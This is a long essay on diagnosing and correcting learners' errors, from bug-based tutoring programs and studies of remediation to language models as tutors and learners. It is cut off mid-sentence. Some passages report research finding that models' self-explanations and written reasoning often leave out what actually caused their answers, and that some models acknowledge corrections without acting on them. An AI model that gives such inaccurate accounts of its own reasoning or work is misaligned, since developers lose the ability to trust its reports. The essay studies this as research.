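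Constraints also work badly when the answer contains little information. The final answer to these statistics problems is either "reject" or "do not reject", so the program had to make students enter their intermediate results. Kodaganallur and colleagues found that another constraint-based tutor, which teaches the database language SQL, sometimes "corrected" solutions that were right but unexpected.

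All these programs can identify a cause only if somebody has described it beforehand. A program called ACM partly avoided this limit by assembling bugs from smaller parts. Each bug combined an action with a set of conditions for taking it. With *A* actions and *P* possible conditions, ACM could represent about *A* × 2^*P* bugs, so five actions and ten conditions would give 5,120. VanLehn explains that the program needs much more of the student's work to choose among so many bugs.

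### Language models as diagnosers

A language model can suggest what a student may have been thinking without a list of bugs. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested how well such suggestions match human tutors' judgement. They collected 922 conversations from an online learning platform, each about a student's answer to a multiple-choice maths question. They kept only conversations in which the tutor thought it at least 75% likely that the student had a particular misconception. There were 546 different misconceptions. Most occurred only once, and none of those in the test set appeared in the training data, so a system couldn't succeed by learning to recognise a few common ones.

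Their method has three steps:

1. A language model reads the question, the student's answer and the conversation, and writes a short guess at the misconception.
2. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, compares this guess with the tutors' labels and picks out the closest few.
3. A language model reorders this shortlist, and the label it puts first is the diagnosis.

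Breaking the task up made a large difference. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to choose directly from all 546 labels, it ranked the right one first less often than a simple keyword-matching program did. Having Claude reorder the shortlist also helped, moving the right label up to first place in 73 of 229 cases. The best system overall used Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller open model that Mitton and colleagues had trained further on the platform's conversations.

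The figure of 73 measures how much the third step added, not how often the final diagnosis was right. That step also can't do much about a bad guess, because its prompt has Claude compare the labels with the guess rather than with the conversation. Similarly worded diagnoses can also describe different mathematical errors. In one case, the system diagnosed a student as believing that the gradient of a line is the horizontal change, while the tutor's diagnosis was that the student took the gradient to be the point where the line crosses the *y*-axis.

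Another example casts doubt on the tutors' labels. A student who had to work out 7² chose 14. The tutor explained that 7² means 7 × 7, the student answered 49, and the conversation soon ended. The tutor labelled the error "Confuses squaring and multiplying by 2 or doubling", whereas the system's diagnosis was "Multiplies base by exponent instead of raising to power". Either would explain the 14, and nothing in the conversation favours one over the other. The tutor could have checked by asking for 7³, because a student who multiplies by the exponent would have said 21.

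Mitton and colleagues treat the tutor's label as correct. These tutors were confident, and unlike most tutors they had to think about misconceptions, so they may have judged better than the tutors in Jeong and colleagues' study. But a system that always agreed with them would reproduce their mistakes.

### Asking a model why it went wrong

When the learner is a language model, the easiest way to look for the cause of an error is to ask the model. It will usually give a fluent explanation, but the explanation may have little to do with the actual cause.

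In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 without writing out any working. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that it had to end in 5, because 6 + 9 does. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in schools but not the one it had used. This is probably because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but learned to do arithmetic in some other way during training.

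The answer here was correct, and the model is now old. But if the model had answered 85 because its estimate of size was too low, the same explanation would have led the developer to suspect a carrying error, and a lesson on carrying would have addressed a procedure the model wasn't using.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, that reasoning can leave out what caused the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, asked models questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint led a model to switch to that answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Newer models may do better, but the experiment also shows how to find a cause without relying on the model's account. The researchers knew that the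 hint mattered because the answer changed when they removed it.

People aren't always good at describing their own methods. *Enhancing PIXIE's Tutoring Capabilities* (Moore and Sleeman, 1988) describes an algebra tutor that reconstructed a student's faulty working and asked whether the student had done something like it. Students often said no when the reconstruction was more detailed than their own working or simplified the equation in a different style. One student rejected a reconstruction that differed from their own working only by an extra line dividing both sides by 7.

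Experts have a similar difficulty explaining how they tutor. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave novice tutors written advice on responding to a student's mistake, drawn either from interviews with expert tutors or from a language model that had read experts' actual replies. The novices wrote better replies with the model's advice. However, GPT-4o both wrote that advice and scored the replies, though experienced tutors also rated a sample.

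Students' explanations are still more useful than these examples suggest. A child who borrows from the wrong column works on paper, one step at a time, and can point to the step, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku did its addition without writing out any steps. When students in Jeong and colleagues' study explained more, they gave their tutors more statements to check, which can help even if the students don't know where their ideas came from. A developer can likewise use a model's explanation to suggest what to test.

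### Problems that separate one cause from another

Instead of asking for an explanation, a tutor can choose a new problem on which the possible causes would lead to different answers. The program IDEBUGGY did this for subtraction. It kept a list of the diagnoses that fitted the student's answers so far and tried to construct a problem that would produce a different answer under each. For example, two bugs that both give 25 for 52 − 37 give different answers for 53 − 37. According to VanLehn, this method can be as accurate as a fixed test with far fewer problems, although students sometimes had to wait while the program searched for the next one.

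PIXIE, the algebra tutor, badly needed such problems because on its harder levels as many as 12 faulty methods could lead to the same answer. For example, a student solving 3*x* + 4*x* = 21 might treat 3*x* as *x* + 3 and 4*x* as *x* + 4, which gives 2*x* + 7 = 21. The student might then subtract the 7 correctly, get 2*x* = 14, and forget to halve the 14. Another student might make the same first mistake, then add the 7 instead of subtracting it, get 2*x* = 28, and halve it correctly. Both students would answer 14, but their answers would differ if the equation had different numbers.

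Moore and Sleeman found that some pairs of methods can't be told apart by any choice of numbers. PIXIE therefore also checked the student's intermediate steps and, if these didn't show which method the student had used, prompted the student to solve the problem again and show more working.

This approach suits models even better than students, since a developer can start a fresh session, change one thing and run the task again. Suppose the coding assistant explains that it "overlooked" its temporary files. It may have lost track of them during a long session, or it may assume that the developer wants to inspect them. To find out which, the developer could set several short tasks that each need only one temporary file. If the assistant had been losing track, it should now delete the file nearly every time, but if it assumes the developer wants the file, it should still leave it behind. The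 two causes need different corrections. An assistant that loses track needs to keep a list of the files it creates, while one that makes the wrong assumption needs to be told that nobody will look at them.

There is less reason to find the cause of an error when the correction would be the same whatever the cause. VanLehn said in 1987 that even a perfect model of a student's subtraction bug is unnecessary if the tutor is only going to teach the procedure again. He added that researchers assumed detailed diagnosis would make tutoring more effective, but that nobody had tried to check.

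## Whether correcting the cause beats reteaching the method

By 1987, a group at the University of Aberdeen had begun to test whether diagnosing errors makes tutoring more effective. In *Studies of diagnosis and remediation with high school algebra students*, Sleeman, Kelly and colleagues (1989) had human tutors help students who made mistakes with linear equations. Some tutors used reteaching, which meant explaining the correct procedure regardless of the type of error. Others identified the error and explained why it was wrong. The group called this model-based remediation, after the tutor's model of the student's faulty method. In an earlier report on six such studies, published under the same title, Martinak (1987) also called it error-specific remediation and described it as pointing out the student's errors before reteaching the correct procedure.

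Moore and Sleeman reproduce both treatments as they appeared in PIXIE, the group's algebra program. In the example, a student has rewritten 7*x* = 4 as *x* = 4. The table shows roughly what the student would read under each treatment, and under two other kinds of feedback that matter in later experiments.

| Feedback | What the student reads |
|---|---|
| Bare notice | That's wrong. Try again. |
| Reteaching | Divide both sides by 7, which gives *x* = 4/7. |
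| Error-specific remediation | You divided only one side by 7. You should divide both. (The reteaching message follows.) |
| Goal feedback | You want *x* alone on one side, with the two sides still equal. |

Error-specific remediation is reteaching plus a remark about the student's own mistake. In *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring*, Nicolson (1992) reports that students given either treatment did better than a control group that had no help with their errors, but neither group did better than the other. If the third premise were right, the added remark should have helped.

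Sleeman and colleagues limited their conclusion to cases where both the initial teaching and the remediation are mainly "rule-based and procedural". For such teaching, they concluded that an ordinary teaching program would work as well as an intelligent one that diagnosed errors. Their conclusion carries some weight because they had spent years building a diagnostic tutor. However, failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. Human tutors vary in how well they explain things, and that variation could hide a modest benefit from diagnosing errors.

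Shute (1995), in *SMART*, called the evidence "equivocal". She cited Sleeman and colleagues and one other study, which found no advantage in correcting specific errors, and several studies, some of them her own, which found an advantage for more personal help. She also observed that researchers had mostly built student models without evaluating them.

### A small experiment that favoured diagnosis

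Nicolson could make a cleaner comparison with SUMIT, a program that gives children practice in written arithmetic. Children must enter every step, including the crossed-out digit and the borrowed ten, so the program can respond at the point where a child goes wrong. It recognises up to 20 bugs for each of the four operations, drawn from a large collection of mistakes that children made with an earlier version. Nicolson could switch off the diagnosis and leave the rest of the program unchanged.

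Suppose a child adding 37 and 58 types 8 in the tens column instead of 9. With diagnosis on, the program would remind the child to add the 1 carried from the units, while with it off the child would hear a warning tone and read "Bad luck, please try again". Both versions explained the correct step if the child asked for help or had made three errors on the same sum, and neither let the child continue without entering the right digit.

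Nicolson split a class of nine-year-olds into two groups of eleven, matched on a written subtraction test. Each child had two 30-minute sessions with one version of the program, then took an equivalent written test. Scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations with diagnosis and 0.30 without, but the difference between the groups' gains was not statistically significant. Among children who had scored below 29 out of 30 at the start, the diagnostic group got rid of significantly more bugs.

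Nicolson acknowledged that the study could establish little, because it covered one task in one school, a few children accounted for most of the effect, and the program itself helped more than the diagnosis did. One child in the diagnostic group went from 5 to 30 out of 30, which alone raised that group's average by more than two marks.

A more basic problem is that the comparison group didn't get reteaching, at least not right away. After a first mistake, a child in that group was told only that something was wrong. So the experiment mostly compared a specific hint with an error message, and a specific hint might help more even without a diagnosis. For example, "Now add the three digits in the tens column" would also have helped the child who typed 8, whatever caused the mistake.

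The example message tells the child what to do next, and it doesn't really name a wrong idea either. SUMIT used its diagnosis to choose which piece of the correct method to mention, whereas the Aberdeen tutors also told students what they had done wrong. The third premise, as tutors usually put it, is about telling students what they did wrong. Nicolson's result is better evidence that knowing the cause helps a tutor choose what to say than that the student needs to hear the cause.

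Nicolson suggested several reasons why the two sets of results differed. SUMIT's comparison changed only one thing. Its list of bugs came from mistakes children had made with the program, and its messages were short, while error-specific remediation in the algebra studies was lengthy and left less time for teaching the method. The children may also have needed different things. A child who understands subtraction but slips can find the mistake once told there is one, but a child who doesn't understand it well may respond to "try again" by inventing a faulty patch, like the repairs Brown and VanLehn described.

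### Telling students the goal

McKendree (1990), in *Effective Feedback Content for Tutoring Complex Skills*, separated some of these ingredients. She varied the feedback students received after an error in the Geometry Tutor, a program in which students build proofs. Some were told only that they had made an error, others why it was an error, and others about the goals of the proof, meaning what they needed to establish at that point to reach the conclusion.

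Students who received feedback about the goal did best. They corrected the wrong step more often than the others, and they kept their advantage after McKendree took the feedback away. This counts against a simple reading of the third premise, because feedback that explained the error helped less than feedback about the goal.

To explain why, McKendree simulated how the students learned. In the simulation, a student can use a statement of the goal immediately, both to choose the next step and to learn how proofs of that kind fit together. The reason for an error rules out one step but doesn't point to the right one. A proof often has many possible next steps, so ruling out one leaves the student with nearly as many choices as before. In column subtraction, there may be only one sensible alternative to the faulty step, so explaining the error almost tells the student what to do instead.

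How long students practise also matters. In an experiment with a tutor for the programming language LISP, students who received explanations of their errors were more likely to correct them at the first attempt, but did no better on a later exam. The program had given everyone enough practice to reach a high standard, so the explanations saved time but did not raise the final level of skill. In the Geometry Tutor, students worked through a fixed set of problems and could finish them while still misunderstanding the material, and better feedback led to better results. A test of the third premise can therefore miss a benefit if it measures only what students know at the end and not how long they took to learn it.

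### Texts that state the wrong idea and rebut it

The best evidence that naming a wrong idea helps comes from studies of reading rather than tutoring. A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong, and explains the correct idea. For example, one on the seasons might say that many people think summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun, point out that the northern and southern hemispheres have summer at opposite times of year, and then explain the tilt of the Earth's axis. An ordinary text would explain the tilt without mentioning the misconception.

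This is close to the comparison Sleeman and colleagues made, with the author in place of the tutor. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 learners and found that refutation texts improved learning by an average of 0.41 standard deviations. This moderate effect favours mentioning the error, and it is based on far more people than any of the tutoring experiments.

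The evidence from refutation texts doesn't favour diagnosing the individual, though, because the writer has never met the reader. The writer picks a common misconception and addresses every reader as though they might have it. Where a few misconceptions are very common, most of the benefit may come from knowing the subject's usual mistakes. School algebra is harder to treat this way because it has many rare mal-rules.

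Another way to bring errors into a lesson is to ask students to explain somebody else's mistake. Booth, Siegler and colleagues, in *Improving skill at solving equations through better encoding of algebraic concepts*, had some algebra students explain how and why incorrect worked examples were wrong. Other students explained correct examples, explained both kinds, or used the school's tutoring program as usual. Scores on conceptual questions rose by 7% among students who explained examples of any kind and fell by 1% among those who explained none.

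Students who began with low or medium conceptual knowledge tended to do better explaining wrong examples than correct ones, and the reverse seemed true of those who began with high conceptual knowledge. This fits Nicolson's impression that diagnosis mostly helped weaker children, and it is a reason to distrust averages over a whole class.

### What could reconcile the results

One possible explanation is that naming the error helps with concepts but makes little difference to procedures. Sleeman and colleagues limited their claim in this way. A student who has learned the wrong step can replace it by learning the right one, but a student who believes that summer comes from being near the Sun may read a good account of the Earth's tilt and keep the old belief alongside it, since the conflict is never pointed out.

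However, the line between procedures and concepts isn't sharp. Booth and colleagues found that particular errors in solving equations were associated with particular gaps in understanding. For instance, some students don't see the minus sign as part of a term, and they learn "to remove a term, subtract it from both sides" without noticing that this works only for positive terms. The tutoring program helped, but about a third of students still lacked each concept tested.

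So a tutor who corrects a bug may still be correcting a symptom. Moore and Sleeman asked two researchers to read records of students' work with PIXIE and describe the misconceptions they saw. One wrote that a student might not understand that an equation has two sides that must stay in balance. PIXIE's message to the student who divided only one side by 7 addressed the step rather than this idea. It stated that the step was wrong and that both sides had to be divided, but gave no reason. A student could follow this and still not see why adding 3 to only one side is also wrong. If "the cause" means that the student has no idea of balance, the message did not address it. The human tutors in the algebra studies, however, did explain why an error was wrong.

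The results may also differ because a student's bugs can appear and disappear. If the student has switched to another repair by the time the tutor speaks, a remark about the old one is out of date, while an explanation of the correct method still applies. SUMIT had an advantage here because it responded to each wrong digit as the child typed it.

Whether naming the cause beats reteaching also depends on how often the tutor diagnoses it correctly. Suppose that, compared with reteaching, naming the right cause gains a student *b* marks and naming a wrong one loses *c* marks. If the diagnosis is right with probability *p*, naming the cause beats reteaching on average only when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If *b* and *c* are equal, the tutor has to be right more than half the time, and more often still if diagnosis takes time away from teaching. A program with a well-tuned list of subtraction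 bugs could plausibly be right that often, but the tutors Jeong and colleagues studied probably could not, since they detected only 7% of students' false ideas.

None of these experiments varied all of these factors together, so each explanation remains a guess that fits the results. The results agree that specific help after an error is better than none, but they don't establish how much of that help has to be about the error.

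### Giving a tutor the wrong diagnosis

The obvious way to test whether a diagnosis matters is to give some tutors a false one. This would be hard to justify with struggling children, but Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) did it with simulated students in *MisconceptDialogue*. Their experiment gave little support to their introduction's claim that automated tutoring can approach the effectiveness of expert human tutors "but only when the system accurately diagnoses the misconception", a statement that treats the third premise as settled.

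The tutors were five open-weight language models (models anyone can download) with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Lee and colleagues first tested whether these models could do what a diagnosing tutor has to do.

The models were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On 2,262 answers from tutoring conversations, three quarters of them correct, the models recognised 44% of the correct answers on average when they saw only the student's last response. When they saw the whole conversation, this fell to 20%, while the share of wrong answers they caught rose from 57% to 79%. The extra context had made them more likely to call any answer wrong. On two other collections, which contained only wrong answers, this tendency looked like an improvement.

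Detecting an error and identifying its cause were separate skills. Given a wrong answer and a list of 55 misconceptions, the best model, Qwen3.5-9B, ranked the right misconception first 54.5% of the time. Mistral-7B, which had been the best at separating right answers from wrong in the mixed collection, did so at most 25.5% of the time. If a wrong diagnosis does as much harm as a right one does good, naming the cause helps on average only when more than half of the diagnoses are right. Only Qwen3.5-9B would have met that threshold, by 4.5 percentage points.

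The main experiment used 106 scenarios. In each, GPT-5-mini played a student with a particular misconception, the tutor talked with the student for up to five turns, and the student then tried a problem that the tutor hadn't discussed. The table shows how often a language model judged that the student had succeeded, averaged over the five tutors.

| What the tutor was told | Students who succeeded |
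|---|---|
| Nothing about the error | 78.5% |
| That the answer was wrong, but not why | 77.9% |
| The right diagnosis | 76.6% |
| The tutor's own diagnosis | 81.3% |
| A deliberately wrong diagnosis | 80.8% |

Tutors with the right diagnosis had the lowest figure and tutors with a false one had nearly the highest, though none of these differences was statistically significant. With 530 conversations per row, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of seven points or more, but it could have missed a benefit of around five. Lee and colleagues also kept the broad type of misconception the same when they swapped diagnoses, for example replacing one conceptual misconception with another. So the tutor with a false diagnosis still knew roughly what kind of trouble the student was in.

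These results could mean that diagnosis adds nothing. They could also mean that the tutors ignored the diagnosis and taught as they would have anyway, that the student recovered regardless of what the tutor did, or that the judge couldn't tell good learning from bad. Lee and colleagues lean towards the explanations involving the tutors or the student, because three different judges all rated the wrong diagnosis slightly above the right one. If the tutors ignored the diagnosis, the experiment shows something about how small models use instructions, but very little about whether naming a cause helps a learner.

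The tutor's assigned teaching approach made little difference either. In a separate experiment with 2,250 conversations, Lee and colleagues assigned each tutor one of five approaches, including explaining the rule directly and confronting students with a contradiction in their own reasoning. Average success rates differed by less than seven points across the five. However, the tutors often didn't follow their assigned approach. For example, those assigned to direct instruction rarely used wording typical of it.

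### Why a simulated student limits the result

A child with a misconception doesn't know the right answer, but GPT-5-mini solved 98.1% of the test problems when Lee and colleagues didn't ask it to play a student. When it played a student with a misconception, it solved 6.6% without a tutor and 81.3% after tutoring.

Lee and colleagues take the fall to 6.6% as a sign that the simulated student adopted the misconception, and the uneven recovery across types of misconception as a sign that it wasn't simply agreeing with every tutor. Both points are fair, but the rise to 81.3% doesn't show that the student learned anything, because it had the ability all along. Its instructions told it to stay consistent with the misconception but allowed it to show understanding gradually if the tutor was effective. It therefore had to decide when a tutor had done enough for it to stop acting out the misconception.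 A sensible-sounding explanation might be enough, whether or not it addressed the misconception.

A real student's misconception can survive a sensible explanation, which is why a tutor might need to name it. A simulated student that abandons its misconception after any competent teaching can't show the advantage of naming it, even if that advantage exists. The experiment is therefore limited as evidence about people. It might be more informative about correcting a model that already has the right answer available but fails to use it, like the pretrained models whose internal activity indicated the missing minus sign.

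Some of the simulated students made only an instance fix. In one scenario, a runner who normally runs for an hour a day, Monday to Friday, cuts 20 minutes from Thursday's run and adds 10 to Friday's. In the conversations that Lee and colleagues quote, the student worked out the correct total of 290 minutes during the lesson but then misapplied the method to the test problem. All five tutors failed on this scenario with every approach they tried.

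### Two scores for the same conversations

Even the 81.3% figure depends on the scoring rule. Lee and colleagues also scored the same 2,250 conversations with a rule common in mathematics benchmarks, which requires the exact correct answer in the student's final response. By that rule, only 42.1% of students succeeded. The 39-point gap came entirely from the scoring and was far larger than any effect of the tutor, the approach or the diagnosis.

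In 949 conversations, the judge scored the student's response as a success and the exact-match rule scored it as a failure. In 222 of those, a more tolerant program found the right number in the response, so the strict rule had rejected it because of how the student wrote the answer. In the other 727, even the tolerant program failed the student. The judge was crediting a paraphrase or sound reasoning, and its instructions were to count conceptual understanding even if the student made an arithmetic mistake.

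Human raters mostly agreed with the judge. In 100 conversations chosen for their quality, the raters found that the student had understood in 88%, compared with 89% for the judge and 52% for the exact-match rule. On 100 rougher conversations, the raters and the judge again differed by no more than two percentage points. The judge also made mistakes that matter for a rule fix. One student who had learned integration by parts kept making the same poor choice of which part to integrate, which made the problem harder each time. The judge passed this student for applying the formula correctly, but the human raters did not.

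For the third premise, it matters more that changing the scoring rule didn't strengthen the case for diagnosis. The conditions differed by at most 4.9 points with the judge and 3.1 points with exact matching. But anyone comparing success rates from different studies of tutoring or model correction needs to know how each study scored its answers, because scoring alone could produce a 20-point difference between two methods.

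### When the learner is a model

*MisconceptDialogue* tested models as tutors, but its results also hint at how models behave as learners. The tutors were supposed to act on a diagnosis of the cause of an error, given in their prompts, yet they did about equally well whether the diagnosis was true or false. A developer who tells a model "you left the files because you assumed I wanted to inspect them" is relying on it to make better use of a diagnosis than these tutors did. The comparison is imperfect because the developer is describing the model's own error, and larger models may make more use of what they read.

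In *No Need for Explanations*, Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025) tested models as learners. They put example maths problems with both right and wrong answers in a model's prompt, then gave the model new problems. Some prompts also explained the error in each wrong answer and how to fix it. Models of different sizes did better without these explanations, although many researchers had assumed that models need them to benefit from seeing mistakes.

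The wrong answers themselves helped more than extra correct answers did, so the models were benefiting from the contrast between wrong and correct answers. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the written explanations tied the models too closely to the particular mistakes they described, and that models did better when they had to work out for themselves what was wrong.

This seems to contradict the results for refutation texts, where saying what is wrong helps, but the two comparisons differ. In a study of refutation texts, the ordinary text doesn't mention the wrong idea, whereas both of the models' prompts showed the wrong answer and only the commentary on it changed. The students in Booth and colleagues' study are a closer match, because they too saw a wrong solution and had to work out for themselves why it was wrong. One of the objections to diagnostic tutoring that Shute lists comes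 from Derry and Lajoie (1993), who held that the student should do the diagnosing rather than the tutor. That approach may suit a capable language model well.

Developers still have reason to address causes. The examples in these prompts were a general lesson about maths problems, whereas a developer usually wants to change one thing that a model keeps doing. The models tested in 2025 are also much less capable than today's. And a wrong answer beside a right one shows what should change, but not how far the change should go. If the developer shows the coding assistant a folder with three debug files in it and the same folder without them, the assistant might infer that it should delete temporary files, or that it should delete every file it created, including the log that the developer wanted to keep. One sentence of explanation would resolve the ambiguity, and so would a second pair of folders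 in which the log file stays.

The developer could borrow the wrong-diagnosis control to test whether explaining the cause helps. They would correct the assistant in several fresh sessions, using the same before-and-after folders each time. In some sessions they would add nothing, in others the cause that earlier tests pointed to, and in the rest a plausible cause that those tests ruled out. The assistant would then get new tasks that leave different kinds of files behind. If it does equally well with the true cause and the false one, it is learning from the folders, and the developer can skip the explanation.

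## Accepting a correction and acting on it

The fourth premise is that the learner takes up the correction. Even when a tutor finds the right cause and explains it clearly, the student may nod and go on subtracting as before. Tutors often check this by asking "Do you understand?", but students' answers are a poor guide.

*Inferring What the Student Knows in One-to-One Tutoring* (Person, Graesser and colleagues, 1994) compared students' answers with their exam scores and course grades, using the 44 research-methods sessions that Graesser and colleagues also analysed. Questions like "Do you understand?" made up 35% of the tutors' questions. Students answered yes to 57% of them and no to 7%, and didn't answer the rest.

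| How often the student... | Correlation with exam score | Correlation with course grade |
|---|---|---|
| said yes, they understood | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| said no, they didn't | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| gave a wrong, vague or missing answer to the tutor's questions | −0.52 | −0.49 |

The number of times a student said yes was almost unrelated to achievement, and students who more often said no tended to do better in the exam. Perhaps a student has to know a fair amount to notice what is missing. Some students may also say yes out of politeness, since admitting confusion can sound like a complaint about the tutor's explanation. Only 27 students received grades, and only a tenth of the exam questions covered material from the sessions. The correlations therefore show which students give which answers, not whether a particular explanation worked.

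Chi, Siler and colleagues (2001), in *Learning from human tutoring*, used a more direct measure, a test on the lesson's topic. How often the eighth-graders commented on their own understanding without being asked correlated strongly (about 0.8) with their scores on the harder questions. Their replies to "Do you understand?" didn't correlate with learning. A correlation from 11 students could easily be too high, but both studies suggest that a tutor learns more by setting another problem than by asking students whether they understand.

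Models also acknowledge corrections without acting on them. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Klissarov, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who read a long explanation and replied "be concise". One leading model shortened the explanation. Another replied that it would keep its responses "concise and to the point" but left the explanation as it was. The second model may have mistaken the comment's scope and applied it only to later replies, but its response is not evidence that those replies would be shorter.

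### What students were doing when they learned

Chi and colleagues compared how much the eighth-graders learned in free and prompted sessions, using students from the same project as Jeong and colleagues' study of diagnosis. Tutors made an average of 327 explanatory statements in a free session and 7 in a prompted one, where they also gave less than half as much feedback. The two groups still did about equally well on the test. The largest gap was on questions about health, where the prompted students scored 41% and the others 31%, but even that gap was not statistically significant.

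Nine of the 11 freely tutored students had heard their tutor state the answers to some of the test questions, and they earned 75% of the points on those questions. The prompted students taught by the same nine tutors earned 44%. Since the two groups scored equally well overall, the prompted students must have done better on the other questions. So explanations helped mostly with the facts they contained, and students still lost a quarter of the points on questions whose answers their tutor had given them.

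Students may still need help. In the prompted sessions, tutors mostly gave hints and asked leading questions about the material, and students went back to the text about eight times as often as in the free sessions. Reading ability heavily affected how much students learned in the prompted sessions but made little difference in the free ones. A weak reader might have been better off with the tutor's explanations.

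VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, looked for the moments when students learned. They recorded about 125 hours of physics tutoring, in which two experienced tutors helped 42 university students. Each test question isolated one principle, such as the rule that a taut string pulls on whatever it is tied to. If a student missed a principle on the pre-test but used it on the post-test, the researchers could go back to every point in the session where it had come up. They examined eight students closely and found 66 cases in which a student had missed a principle on the pre-test. In only 23 of those cases had the student gained the principle by the post-test.

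VanLehn and colleagues found that students rarely learned a principle, whatever the tutor explained, unless they had reached an impasse over it. Their definition of an impasse is broader than repair theory's and includes getting stuck, making an error, and getting a step right while expressing doubt. After an impasse, explanations were sometimes associated with learning, though the kind that helped differed from principle to principle. An earlier paper on the physics sessions, *What Makes a Tutorial Event Effective?*, concludes that too much help can prevent learning.

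A correction may therefore work partly by creating an impasse. A student with the Borrow-No-Decrement bug never gets stuck, so "that's wrong" may be the first sign that there is a mistake to look for. If the tutor does the borrowing instead, the student never finds out that their method is wrong.

The physics study shows only an association, which may have arisen because tutors stepped in early on the principles that students found hardest. VanLehn and colleagues also found the pattern only on their third analysis of the sessions. In the first, several features, including shorter discussions, correlated with learning, but none did once they controlled for the difficulty of each principle. Still, earlier research on people learning without a tutor had led them to expect that impasses would matter.

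### Models that repeat a wrong answer

If impasses were all that mattered, a language model should learn well from being told it is wrong. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, tested this under conditions that favoured the model. Their procedure was a loop:

1. A model, the solver, answers a question.
2. If the answer is wrong, a second model that has the correct answer, and a full worked solution where one exists, writes feedback. A filter removes the final answer if it appears.
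3. The solver reads the question again, along with all its earlier answers and the feedback on each, and tries again.
4. The loop ends when the solver is right or has had ten further chances.

The study compared three levels of feedback. The simplest was a notice that the answer was wrong. In the second, the model solving the problem wrote its own feedback after seeing the correct answer. In the third, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback. The nine tasks included competition mathematics, trivia, graduate-level science questions and five-digit multiplication. The models tested were three Llama models and two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

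Better feedback raised accuracy. On a set of competition problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with GPT-4.1 mini's feedback, 26.7 points more than with the bare notice. But accuracy usually levelled off after two to four rounds, below the target, which Jiang and colleagues define as the score of an ideal model that used all the feedback it received. Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points short on the competition problems and 3 to 8 points short on the science questions.

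The science questions show that understanding the feedback isn't the only difficulty. Each question had four options, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt, even if it was told only that its answers were wrong. With only that feedback, Maverick still had about 14% of these questions wrong at the end. Jiang and colleagues observed that solvers often kept returning to the same one or two options on multiple-choice questions.

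Another model, o4-mini, classified the problems that the Claude models never solved. Depending on the task, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to the solver's failure to use good feedback, and most of the rest to bad feedback. People who checked a sample agreed with 96% of its labels. However, a solver that fails to use good feedback may be disregarding the hint, or it may be trying to follow the hint but lack the skill. Jiang and colleagues also set multiplication problems with unfamiliar rules, treating ordinary-looking numbers as base 16, and no solver got above 20%. That looks at least partly like inability, as when a student accepts that they borrowed incorrectly in subtraction but still can't do it correctly.

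Making the solver's output more random with each attempt helped very little. Generating 25 answers at a time and discarding any the solver had already given helped more, but accuracy still fell short of the target. The solvers got stuck on different questions, so impossible questions don't fully explain the failures.

Klissarov and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models, with hard problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning. Larger Gemini models tended to do better. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost the same before feedback, but GPT-5 improved more with it. All four models still left many problems unsolved. In one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Flash received a specific objection to a step in its solution, wrote "I think I should stick with my answer", and gave the same formula again. After a second, more detailed hint,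 it repeated the formula without any reasoning. These models are now well behind the best, and the differences among the four suggest that current models make better use of feedback.

### Confident mistakes

One might expect the most confident mistakes to be the hardest to correct. In people, the opposite often happens. Butterfield and Metcalfe (2001) asked people general-knowledge questions, had them rate their confidence in each answer, told them the correct answers and tested them again. People were more likely to correct the errors they had felt most confident about. Psychologists call this the hypercorrection effect. One explanation is that being wrong about something you felt sure of is surprising, so you pay more attention to the right answer. Another is that people feel confident about subjects they know well, where a new fact has more to attach to. (Whether such corrections last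 is a separate question.)

Jiang and colleagues looked for a link between confidence and resistance to feedback in two Llama models on five-digit multiplication. They measured confidence as the average probability the model assigned to each token of its first answer. Confidence had no significant correlation with accuracy after feedback, so on this measure the models showed neither hypercorrection nor greater resistance to correcting confident answers.

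Two differences between the experiments could explain the contrast. A person rates one answer, whereas the average probability covers all the model's written working, most of which may be routine. Asking the model the same question many times and counting how often its answers agree would measure confidence more closely, and might give a different result. The people also heard the correct answer and only had to remember it, while the models had to work it out from hints.

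Surprise may also affect people and models in more deeply different ways. It can change what a person remembers, but a model's weights stay the same while it reads, however improbable the correction was under the model. Any extra influence a surprising comment has must come from what the model learned in training.

### Why a small model repeats a failed command

When an AI agent runs a command that fails, the program running the agent normally adds the command and the error message to the model's input, then asks the model to continue. The error message is dependable feedback because it comes from the computer itself. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) found that having this record in the input makes small models more likely to repeat the mistake.

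Gumaan tested six models with between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, in a simulated office where they could look up contacts or create calendar events. For each faulty command, Gumaan calculated the model's probability of writing it before the attempt and again after showing the model the failure. Among four candidate commands, the average probability of choosing the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The share of cases in which the model's most likely next output was an exact copy of the failed command rose from 0% to 19%.

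The model might have misunderstood the error message, or it might have copied text that was in front of it. To separate these, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement along the lines of "Call recorded". The total effect then splits into two parts, each a change in the natural logarithm of the probability of writing the failed command:

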